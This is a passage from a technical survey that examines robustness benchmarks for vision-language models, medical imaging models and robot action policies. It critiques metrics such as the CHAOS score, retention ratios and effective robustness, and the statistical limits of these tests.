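The CHAOS score is meant to combine relative and absolute loss:

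$$R = \frac{1}{X}\sum_{x=1}^{X}\left(1 - \frac{1 - A_x}{\left(A_x/A_{\text{clean}}\right)^2 + 1/A_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

Here $A_x$ is the accuracy at severity level $x$, and $X$ is the number of levels. The published scores are multiplied by 100. The numerator is the error rate on damaged inputs, and the denominator contains the square of the retention ratio. In the earlier example, models A and B both retained 80% of their accuracy, with A falling from 90% to 72% and B from 50% to 40%. The formula gives 0.84 for A and 0.77 for B.

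Moured and colleagues wanted the same absolute drop in accuracy to lower the score more for a less accurate model. The formula does this over part of the range. A fall from 80% to 70% scores 0.85, and a fall from 60% to 50% scores 0.79. But a fall from 20% to 10% scores 0.83, although the model has lost half its accuracy.

The cause is the term $1/A_{\text{clean}}$, which becomes very large for weak models. If accuracy falls to zero, the score is $1 - A_{\text{clean}}$. A model that falls from 10% accuracy to zero therefore scores 0.90, almost the same as a model that stays at 80% (0.91). The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but that is true only for a model with perfect accuracy on undamaged charts.

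None of the 13 models was weak enough for this to matter much, but the CHAOS score still mixes accuracy with robustness. GPT-4o lost an average of 13.2 points across the three levels and retained 82% of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL lost 17.6 points and retained 80%. GPT-4o did better on both measures, but Qwen2.5-VL has the higher CHAOS score because it answered more questions correctly.

### MedFM-Robust and medical images

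Medical imaging produces its own kinds of rare input. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 40 perturbations for eight types of medical image. Twelve are general, such as blur and rotation, and 28 imitate specific faults, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans or reflections in endoscope images.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) defined the severity of each perturbation. It compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. A program adjusted each perturbation until the SSIM fell within a target range, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest of five levels to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. Some perturbations could not reach the most severe level.

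The SSIM, like other measures of pixel change, is a poor guide to whether an image has lost evidence. Rotating a scan slightly can lower the SSIM considerably, while removing a small tumour would barely change it.

For segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour, nine of the 15 most harmful perturbations (60%) were specifically medical. The paper concludes that medical faults are disproportionately harmful, but 28 of all 40 perturbations (70%) are medical, so 60% is not in itself disproportionate. The segmentation tests used only 19 perturbations, so the comparison depends on how many of those were medical. When the researchers retrained all of MedSAM, a segmentation model, medical faults did more harm than general ones on three of five datasets and less on the other two.

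VLMs lost the most accuracy when they had to locate something in the image. MedGemma's accuracy on this task fell from 65.4% to 22.3%. On multiple-choice questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images (67.0%) but lost 36.1 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points. Gemini's drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the worst perturbations for this task lowered accuracy by around 8 points, though the two figures may cover different severities or sets of models.

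Cui and colleagues attribute the large losses in locating things to LoRA, a retraining method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters. The VLM results can't establish this, because the models used LoRA for locating things but not for answering questions, so the task and the training changed together. The segmentation results are better evidence, since they compare training methods on the same task. General perturbations lowered SAM-Med2D's score by an average of 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full retraining, on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. The difference was much smaller for MedSAM, which lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full retraining.

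### What averages hide

A model can fail on most rare inputs without a noticeable effect on its average accuracy. Suppose it is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, which make up 99.9% of everything it receives, and on 30% of the rest. Its average accuracy is

$$0.999 \times 95\% + 0.001 \times 30\% = 94.9\%$$

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on ordinary inputs and 30% accurate on rare ones, which make up 0.1% of the total. Out of a million inputs, it makes 49,950 mistakes on ordinary ones and 700 on rare ones. Raising its accuracy on rare inputs to 90% would raise its average accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. But if a mistake on a rare input does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary input, perhaps because a car hits something, those 700 mistakes cause 58% of the total harm. An average weighted by frequency can therefore predict how many mistakes a model will make, but not how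 much harm they will do.

Most benchmarks give every perturbation the same weight, however rare it is in practice. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on images altered in 49 ways, 42 of them at three severities and seven at one, for a total of 133 settings. In an unweighted average, turning an image upside down counts as much as mild JPEG compression, although users upload far more compressed images than upside-down ones.

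To show failures that an average would hide, Saxena and colleagues also report the largest drop in accuracy and a "severe-failure rate", the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the image, Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on clean images. Judging from its published scores, it lost only about 2 points on average over the 133 settings. But its largest loss was 33.9 points, and it failed severely in six settings (4.5%). This rate is a share of the benchmark's settings, so it doesn't predict how often severe failures would occur in use.

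The most harmful changes were not always the most visible ones. The table gives average losses on MMBench over nine models.

| Change to the image | Loss |
|---|---|
| Strong reduction in brightness | 1.6 points |
| Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels | 8.1 points |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Upside-down image | 10.3 points |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that VLMs are sensitive to changes in spatial structure because they process images in small patches, which such changes disrupt. This is plausible for glass blur and for the resampling and stretching that caused the largest losses. However, glass blur did less harm at each step from mild to middle to severe, so its settings may not be in the right order of difficulty, at least for these models.

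### How many trials a rare failure needs

A model can pass every trial in a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

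If a model completes $n$ trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even one failure raises the limit.

Random sampling is especially inefficient when the inputs of interest are rare. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a tester has to collect about 300,000 inputs to get 300 anomalous ones. This is the main reason to create anomalous inputs artificially. But 300 successes on artificial inputs put an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs made in the same way. The tester still has to argue that real anomalous inputs are similar.

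The trials also have to be independent. If a tester damages each of 30 charts in ten ways, the 300 images still show only 30 charts, and a model that finds one chart easy to read may pass all ten versions of it. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has nearly 12,000 questions about factory products but only 410 images. It applies motion blur to half of the images and low lighting to the other half. Even if a model made no mistakes on the 205 or so blurred images, its true failure rate on such images could still be about 1.5%.

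Small samples create the opposite problem when a paper reports the worst of many results. Saxena and colleagues used 532 university-level questions from MMMU-Pro in each setting. Suppose a perturbation randomly switches one answer in ten between right and wrong but makes no difference to accuracy on average. The measured change in accuracy would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the largest loss among 133 such settings would be around 3.6 points by chance alone. Both Molmo2 models had a largest loss of 5.6 points on these questions, so much of that loss could be due to chance. The losses of around 30 points on MMBench are far too large for this explanation.

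Saxena and colleagues fixed the random settings of each perturbation and state that their results therefore don't reflect sampling variance. Fixing the settings makes the experiment repeatable, but a different sample of questions could still have given different results.

### Realism and surviving evidence at high severity

As severity rises, a perturbation may become unrealistic or destroy the evidence the model needs, and either can happen without the other. Fog thick enough to hide a road sign completely is realistic, but it leaves the model nothing to read. Inverting the colours of a photo leaves the sign readable, but few cameras produce such pictures.

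Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboStressBench* that digital noise and pixelation only partly represent what a robot's camera sees. Their benchmark uses physical causes of difficulty, such as transparent cups, glare, odd viewpoints and clutter. They selected difficult pictures from existing datasets, collected new ones, and edited ordinary pictures to create cases that are hard to find.

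The edited pictures can be compared directly with the originals. The Qwen3.6 models' scores fell from 64.3% on the originals to 40.1% on the edited pictures, while the InternVL3.5 models' scores fell only from 10.0% to 9.9%. The second result is weak evidence about robustness, because the InternVL models could hardly answer the questions about the original pictures. Editing can also move or remove the target object, so the researchers relabelled the target whenever an edited picture no longer lined up with its original.

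Biologists can base realistic perturbations on known faults in laboratory data. In *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust*, Duan and Zhang tested models on protein data with missing parts, inaccurate atom positions and formatting errors. The performance of two models, ESM3 and ProNet, collapsed when errors in atom positions went beyond the third severity level. CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from microscope images, was more stable. It resolved details as small as 3.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) under the mildest blur and 8.6 under the strongest. But when the images were shifted sideways, the figure rose from 3.5 to 7.2 at the third level and 64.7 at the fifth. A realistic type of fault can be unrealistically severe, so researchers should report how often each level occurs in real data.

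A human baseline makes it easier to test whether the evidence survives. The CHAOS levels provide one, but its meaning differs by level. Almost everyone could read the charts at the easy level, so a model's losses there are real weaknesses. At the hard level for warping, only four of the 42 participants answered correctly, so a model that fails there may be doing no worse than most people. A single correct answer was enough to define a hard level, and that answer could have been a guess.

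Testers can also compare accuracy on damaged images with accuracy on no image. With black rectangles instead of charts, Qwen2.5-VL answered 9% of the machine-generated questions correctly and 15% of those written by people. Some of these correct answers came from general knowledge, such as the fact that heart disease is the major cause of death in the United States. The model's accuracy on damaged charts at the hard level was far higher, at 49.9%, so many of those charts must still have contained usable evidence.

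Saxena and colleagues build this comparison into a score:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%$$

This measure is called relative corruption error (RCE), but it differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure of the same name. A value of 100% means the damaged image was no more useful to the model than no image. On MMBench, the strongest upsampling, a change to an image's resolution, had an average RCE of 65.6%. RCE is less reliable on MMMU-Pro, where having the image raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points. A chance difference of 1.4 points in accuracy would change the model's RCE by 20 percentage points.

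An RCE near 100% can mean either that the evidence was gone or that the model failed to use it. Telling these apart requires checking whether people, or another model, can still answer correctly. Most of these tests also expect the original answer even if the evidence is gone. In CHAOS, some shifted charts no longer showed the relevant values. An honest refusal to answer would have scored zero, and models typically invented a plausible number, guessed by arithmetic, or answered from memory.

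The answer key can also be wrong when an altered image still contains all the evidence needed to answer. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers for mirrored and colour-inverted images, including for any questions about left and right or about colour. Models lost 10.1 points on the colour-inverted images, and some of that loss may come from correct answers that the test marked wrong.

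## Perturbing a robot's senses, instructions and actions

A robot's mistakes affect its later inputs because each movement changes what its cameras record next, whereas a VLM that misreads one photo doesn't change the next photo. If the gripper drifts by a centimetre, the robot has to choose its next movement from a position that may never have occurred in training, and the next error may be larger. Testers therefore run whole tasks and measure the success rate, the share of runs in which the robot completes the task.

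Suppose a policy (the trained model that chooses the robot's movements) has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each of 200 steps. If it always recovers immediately, it averages 0.2 bad steps per run. If it never recovers, every step after the first mistake is also bad, and the average rises to about 19. When mistakes are rare, the two averages for an error rate $\epsilon$ and $T$ steps are approximately

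$$\epsilon T \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

Doubling the length of the task doubles the first average but quadruples the second. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that vision-language-action (VLA) policies show this faster growth because they learn from fixed recordings and never practise correcting their own mistakes. Adding noise of 2.5% of the permitted range to the movement commands of π0, an openly released policy, reduced its success rate to 52.4%. With 5% noise, it failed completely.

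### The design of LIBERO-MOR

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA policies with 22 perturbations at five points of the control loop. It used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, such as putting a bowl on a plate.

| Point in the loop | Perturbations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 10 | Blur, a partly covered image, a shifted camera |
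| Language | 4 | Paraphrases, typos, missing details, extra clauses |
| Readings of the robot's own position | 3 | Noisy or missing readings |
| Actions | 3 | Noisy, delayed or dropped commands |
| Environment | 2 | Extra objects, altered weight and friction |

Each perturbation has three severities. For example, commands arrive one, three or five steps late, and typos affect 3%, 10% or 24% of characters. Each task has five seeds, which are numbers that fix the random settings. Each perturbed run has a matching clean run with the same task, seed and starting arrangement. With 40 tasks and 22 perturbations, each policy has 13,200 perturbed runs (40 × 22 × 3 × 5) and 200 clean ones, for a total of 93,800 runs across all seven policies.

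The benchmark reports the change in success rate (the absolute drop with a minus sign) and the relative robustness (the retention ratio). The policy π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 97.00% of its clean runs and 62.68% of its perturbed ones. Its change was 62.68 − 97.00 = −34.32 percentage points, and its relative robustness was 62.68/97.00 = 64.62%. The table also gives both success rates, because a weak model can still have high relative robustness.

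| Policy | Clean | Perturbed | Change in points | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00% | 62.68% | −34.32 | 64.62% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50% | 59.50% | −36.00 | 62.30% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00% | 49.67% | −45.33 | 52.29% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00% | 57.38% | −37.62 | 60.40% |
| CogACT | 94.00% | 58.33% | −35.67 | 62.06% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50% | 48.64% | −43.86 | 52.58% |
| UniVLA | 79.00% | 39.68% | −39.32 | 50.23% |

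AVA-VLA beat CogACT by one point on clean runs, but CogACT was almost nine points ahead under perturbation. The clean difference was only two runs out of 200, so the clean test hardly distinguished the two policies.

The average weights every perturbation equally, so the ten visual ones make up 45% of the score. Chen and colleagues point out that a robot with frequent communication delays would need different weights from one that works in poor light.

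### Failures that the average hides

About a third of CogACT's lead over AVA-VLA comes from one perturbation, the distractor instruction, which adds one to three irrelevant clauses to the original instruction. AVA-VLA succeeded in about 1% of these runs. OpenVLA-OFT retained only 0.4% of its success rate without perturbations, compared with 64–67% under the other three language perturbations. The remaining five policies retained about 60% or more when the clauses were added.

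Severity adds another distinction. The table gives success rates at each level for some of the clearest cases.

| Policy and perturbation | Clean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, distractor instruction | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| UniVLA, motion blur | 79.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| π0.5, motion blur | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
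| TBD-VLA, missing position readings | 95.5% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| π0.5, missing position readings | 97.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| π0.5, delayed commands | 97.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% | 35.0% |

UniVLA failed at the mildest blur, while π0.5 degraded gradually, so limiting the strength of the blur would help π0.5 but not UniVLA. TBD-VLA's performance hardly changed as the blur got stronger. π0.5's results stayed flat without position readings, which could mean that it copes well without them or that it never used them much.

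Delayed commands did more harm than dropped commands for every policy. This is probably because a robot that misses a command stays roughly where it was, while one that receives a late command makes a movement meant for an earlier position.

Which part of the loop is most fragile depends on how severe the testers make each perturbation. Guo and colleagues concluded that actions were the most fragile, because π0's success rate averaged 44% under their five action perturbations and 81% under their three language ones. In *LIBERO-MOR*, however, the policies retained more of their success under action perturbations (60.8%) than under visual (55.4%) or language ones (56.4%).

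### Large losses from tiny changes

Some of the losses in *LIBERO-MOR* may not come from the perturbations. JPEG compression at quality 90 is almost invisible, yet π0.5 lost 22.5 points under it. It also lost 22 to 23 points under both mild and strong changes in brightness. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) found that altered lighting lowered π0.5's average success rate on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks by only about two points. The two studies may have used different trained versions of π0.5, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

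A time limit could be partly responsible. Chen and colleagues stopped every run after 220 steps, and a quarter of their tasks come from LIBERO-Long, the group with the longest tasks. If slight disturbances slowed the robot just enough for these tasks to run out of time, π0.5 would score about 73%, which is close to its results at most of the mild levels. But this wouldn't explain why its success rate rose from 75.5% with one extra object to 93.0% with five. Chen and colleagues mention chance and lucky side effects as possible reasons for such reversals, but a rise of 17.5 points over 200 runs is too large to be mostly chance.

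A control run with the perturbation program switched on but set to zero strength would help find the cause. If the right baseline for π0.5 is 74%, the policy retained about 85% of its success instead of 65%. The sharp contrasts between policies, such as those under motion blur, are safer evidence than the overall size of the losses.

### Moving the camera or the robot

*LIBERO-Plus* tested ten policies under seven kinds of change and found them weakest when the camera moved or the arm started in a different pose. Its headline result is that performance fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" perturbations, but this is true of only some of the policies.

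| Policy | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% |

"Modest" is also generous for some of the changes, which included doubling the camera's distance from the scene.

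A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the gripper, so moving the external camera doesn't affect the wrist view. When the researchers blacked out only the external view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both views black, success fell to almost zero.

Training on altered scenes helped with some changes more than others. After further training on more than 20,000 successful runs, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

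Newer policies do much better. When Higham and colleagues ran π0.5 on the *LIBERO-Plus* tasks, it succeeded in 75–85% of runs with a new starting pose and 49–84% of runs with a moved camera, depending on the group of tasks. Researchers now also use these benchmarks to design policies. VLANeXt's developers chose the design of their recent policy partly to maximise its success on *LIBERO-Plus*, so its score there no longer tests how it handles unexpected conditions.

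Perturbations can also occur together. OpenVLA-OFT retained 61% of its success with a moved camera and 79% with image noise. If the two effects were independent, it would retain 0.61 × 0.79, or about 49%, with both. *LIBERO-Plus* tested pairs of perturbations and consistently found less success than this multiplication predicts. Tests of one perturbation at a time, such as *LIBERO-MOR*, may therefore overestimate how well a robot would cope with several at once.

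### Policies that ignore their instructions

Rewording the instructions had the second-smallest average effect in *LIBERO-Plus*, a loss of 25.3 points, and OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6. To test whether this was because the policies understood the new wording, the researchers removed the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on the LIBERO-Object tasks.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, repeated this test on all four groups of tasks.

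| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | Removed | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

In most LIBERO tasks, the arrangement of the objects shows what the robot should do. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed in 10% of runs, which is almost exactly what both policies scored. *LIBERO-Plus* instead reports a significant loss for OpenVLA-OFT only on the long tasks, but Fang and colleagues' result is easier to explain.

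A policy that ignores its instruction will behave the same when the wording changes, which is another case of excessive invariance. A useful test therefore has to change the task as well. *LIBERO-Plus* replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" when both were on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the original object.

Missing details in an instruction create a similar problem. *LIBERO-MOR* may shorten "the black bowl next to the ramekin" to "the black bowl" but still requires the robot to use the original bowl. A careful robot would ask which bowl the user meant, while one that had memorised the scene would succeed. As the chance of removing each detail rose from 25% to 92%, π0.5's success rate increased from 60.5% to 64.0%.

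A policy that ignores an instruction's meaning can still be affected by its text. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 69.1% of runs without any instruction, averaged over the four groups, but in almost none when Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to the correct instruction. The unfamiliar format may have disrupted the model's processing.

Training data probably explain much of this behaviour. Fang and colleagues note that demonstrations in a given scene usually cover only a few tasks, so a policy can learn to associate the scene with those tasks. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training data in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

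### Instructions that contradict habit or the scene

A robot's instructions can conflict with what its policy has learned even when the robot is able to carry them out. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF by pairing familiar scenes with new, feasible instructions. They counted a run as "faithful" if the robot did the new task and "biased" if it did the task it had learned for that scene. The biased rate is thus a robotic counterpart of the prior-following error rate.

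| Policy | Did the new task | Did the learned task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The new tasks may have been harder than the learned ones, so the researchers also removed the object that the learned task required. On one set of tasks, this raised average success from 20% to 40% with the same instructions. The familiar object had therefore caused many, but not all, of the failures.

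They then tried to strengthen the influence of language without retraining the policy. Their method predicts one movement with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With $\omega = 1$ the policy behaves as usual, and larger values give the instruction more weight. The best version, which used a separate model for the prediction without language, raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. The policy still performed the learned task more often than the new one, in 36.2% of runs.

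Other instructions are impossible to follow because they contradict the scene. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing after they had removed the bottle. The robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When a can of alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the robot grasped the can. When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot went for the dressing as usual. These are individual demonstrations and don't show how often such errors happen.

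*LIBERO-PRO* tests robot policies by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4 units. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports results for the same five kinds of change. X-VLA scored 96.8% with changed wording, but 6.8% with a changed task and 0.8% with changed positions. The paper's own policy scored 85.7%, 20.4% and 9.5% on the same three tests.

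Altered instructions do sometimes change what a robot does. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that on LIBERO-Goal, altered instructions often triggered a different behaviour from the training demonstrations, but not the one requested. So an instruction can affect which memorised behaviour a policy carries out without the policy understanding the request.

If the requested object is missing, the robot should stop or report the problem, but ordinary LIBERO scoring counts an idle robot as a failure. Newer benchmarks define correct responses other than completing the task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists kinds of instruction that a robot should decline, including those that mention an absent object, make incompatible demands or assume something false about the scene. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) has 2,826 tasks with such conflicts, some within the instruction and others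 between the instruction and the scene or the laws of physics.

In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot searches a room for an object and has to answer "NOT-FOUND" if it isn't there. The benchmark mixes possible and impossible requests and penalises a robot that gives up before searching properly.

*Leap-VLA* describes policies that keep moving unrelated objects when the instruction doesn't match the scene. To correct this, it adds training examples that pair existing recordings with instructions mentioning an absent object, and labels them with the action of staying still.

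### Successful runs with worse movement

A robot that drops a bowl, picks it up again and puts it on the plate gets the same score as one that places it smoothly. Higham and colleagues therefore measured how robots moved in successful runs, including how long the task took, how much the gripper opened and closed, and how jerky the motion was. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and they estimated it from four consecutive positions $x$ of the gripper, recorded $\Delta t$ seconds apart:

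$$\text{jerk}_t = \frac{\lVert x_{t+3} - 3x_{t+2} + 3x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert}{(\Delta t)^3}$$

Jerk is zero when a robot accelerates steadily and high when it makes sudden corrections. High jerk can wear out a robot's joints, and erratic movement can make people trust the robot less.

The table compares π0.5 and VLANeXt on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks with a moved camera. The last three columns give the typical increase over each policy's movement in unaltered scenes.

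| Policy | Success rate | Duration | Mean jerk | Gripper movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

The success rates are nearly equal, but π0.5's movement deteriorated much more. The increases are relative to each policy's baseline, so they don't show which of the two policies moves more smoothly overall. New background textures lowered π0.5's success rate on the same tasks only from 98.8% to 97.1%, but increased its gripper movement by 26.4%.

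Across 63 combinations of policy, perturbation and task group, runs tended to be longer and the gripper tended to move more when the success rate fell further, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.56 respectively. The success rate therefore partly reflects the quality of movement, but not well enough to replace measuring it.

Measuring only successful runs can also hide deterioration. Suppose a policy normally completes some runs cleanly and others after a clumsy second attempt. If a perturbation makes the second attempts fail, only the clean runs are measured, and the policy's average movement appears to improve. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one reason some perturbations made successful movement less variable. Including the failed runs would help test this explanation.

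### From simulators to physical robots

Simulators make large, matched experiments possible, and 93,800 physical runs would be impractical for most laboratories. But neither *LIBERO-MOR* nor the study of movement quality tested a physical robot, and both leave such tests to future work.

Guo and colleagues tested a real robot arm, a Fairino FR5, on four tasks such as picking up a bowl. They changed the lighting, disturbed the motor calibration, interfered with the communication to the motors and gave spoken instructions in dialect. They left out external pushes, which might have damaged the robot, although pushes had reduced π0's success rate to 37.1% in simulation. For the camera images, they reused the digital perturbations from the simulator.

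Without perturbations, every policy completed all the physical tasks. With them, π0 completed one of the tasks in 37.5% of runs after training on 25 demonstrations, and in 65.0% after training on 100. A version that the researchers trained to withstand perturbations scored 92.5% and 95.0%. Its leads of 55 and 30 points were larger than its 14-point lead in simulation, where it beat π0 by 76.6% to 62.6%, perhaps because the physical training data were so limited. Each physical figure appears to come from only 40 runs, which gives the 65.0% a standard error of about 7.5 points.

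Fang and colleagues' method for strengthening the influence of language also raised success on physical robots, by an average of 17.2 points. In simulation, it had raised π0.5's success by 8.5 points. These results suggest that improvements found in a simulator can carry over to a real robot, but the simulated success rate is a poor guide to the real one. Measuring the difference directly would require the same policy, tasks and perturbations in both settings.

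## What robustness scores predict beyond ordinary accuracy

Robustness tests add to a comparison of models only if accuracy on clean inputs doesn't fully predict accuracy on altered ones. Even then, a test on blurred or noisy photos may be a poor guide to accuracy under natural shifts, where the photos are unaltered but come from a different place, time or camera.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. To separate models that perform unusually well under a shift from models that are simply more accurate, they used each model's accuracy on unshifted data to predict its accuracy under the shift. They then measured how far its actual accuracy was above or below that prediction.

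The estimate comes from 78 "standard" models, which trained only on the usual ImageNet photos and without any technique meant to improve robustness. Each standard model gives one point, with its clean accuracy $x$ on one axis and its shifted accuracy on the other. Taori and colleagues converted both accuracies to logits, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, because the points then lie closer to a straight line. The expected accuracy $\beta(x)$ follows from that line:

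$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its actual shifted accuracy minus the expected one:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the fit gives $b = 1$ and $a = -\ln 2$, so the shift halves a standard model's odds. A standard model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. After the shift, its odds are 2 to 1, an accuracy of 66.7%. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, an accuracy of 81.8%. The table applies this invented baseline to two models that Taori and colleagues use as an example.

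| Model | Clean | Shifted | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| J | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

J is one point more accurate than H on the shifted inputs, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants right answers under this shift. But a standard model with J's clean accuracy would have done much better than J, while H scored 8.3 points higher than expected from its clean accuracy.

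Real values are usually much smaller. The most accurate classifier in the study, an EfficientNet also trained on 300 million extra Google images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model at that level would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, a new set of photos that other researchers collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The EfficientNet lost 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

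### Relative robustness

A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse, by lowering its clean accuracy so far that little is expected of it. Taori and colleagues therefore added another measure, relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that has had some treatment with the same model $f$ without it:

$$\tau(f') = A_{\text{shifted}}(f') - A_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

This is a difference in percentage points between two models. It is not the retention ratio, which LIBERO-MOR also calls relative robustness.

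Suppose a standard model scores 90% on clean inputs and 81.8% on shifted ones, and special training turns it into model H, which scores 80% and 75%. Effective robustness rises from 0 to 8.3 points, but relative robustness is −6.8 points because model H gets fewer shifted inputs right than the standard model did. Replacing an ordinary model that has 80% clean accuracy with an ordinary one that has 90% adds 15.1 points of shifted accuracy but no effective robustness.

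Taori and colleagues tested models on video with ImageNet-Vid-Robust, counting a clip as correct only if the model recognised the object in every one of a group of similar frames. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so they were less accurate than plain ResNet-50 even on the shifted clips.

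Ratios can also make a helpful technique look harmful. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (2025) took models that predict road users' paths and tested them on a dataset they had not trained on. Error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted ones. When one model, QCNet, was trained on one kind of altered data, the increase in its error from familiar data to the new dataset went from 0.349 metres (88.4%) to 0.351 metres (102.0%), which the paper describes as worse robustness. But these figures imply that QCNet's error fell on both datasets, from about 0.39 to 0.34 metres on familiar data and from about 0.74 to 0.70 metres on the new dataset. The percentage rose because the error fell slightly more on familiar data.

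Vision-language models show the trade-off too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on questions that models usually get wrong because of a misleading association. As the share of these questions in the training data rose, the models became more accurate on questions of this kind but less accurate on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned new shortcuts.

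### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a common trend. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such trends in more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. The table gives some of the results. An $R^2$ of 1 means that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly.

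| Clean data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photos of ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10.2, a later reproduction | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photos with random noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, the length of its training or the amount of training data of the same kind changed its accuracy on both tests but kept it on the line. So for many shifts, a test on shifted data would rank models in nearly the same order as the original test. Nearly all the models lose accuracy on ImageNetV2, and the high $R^2$ means only that this loss is predictable, not that the models are robust.

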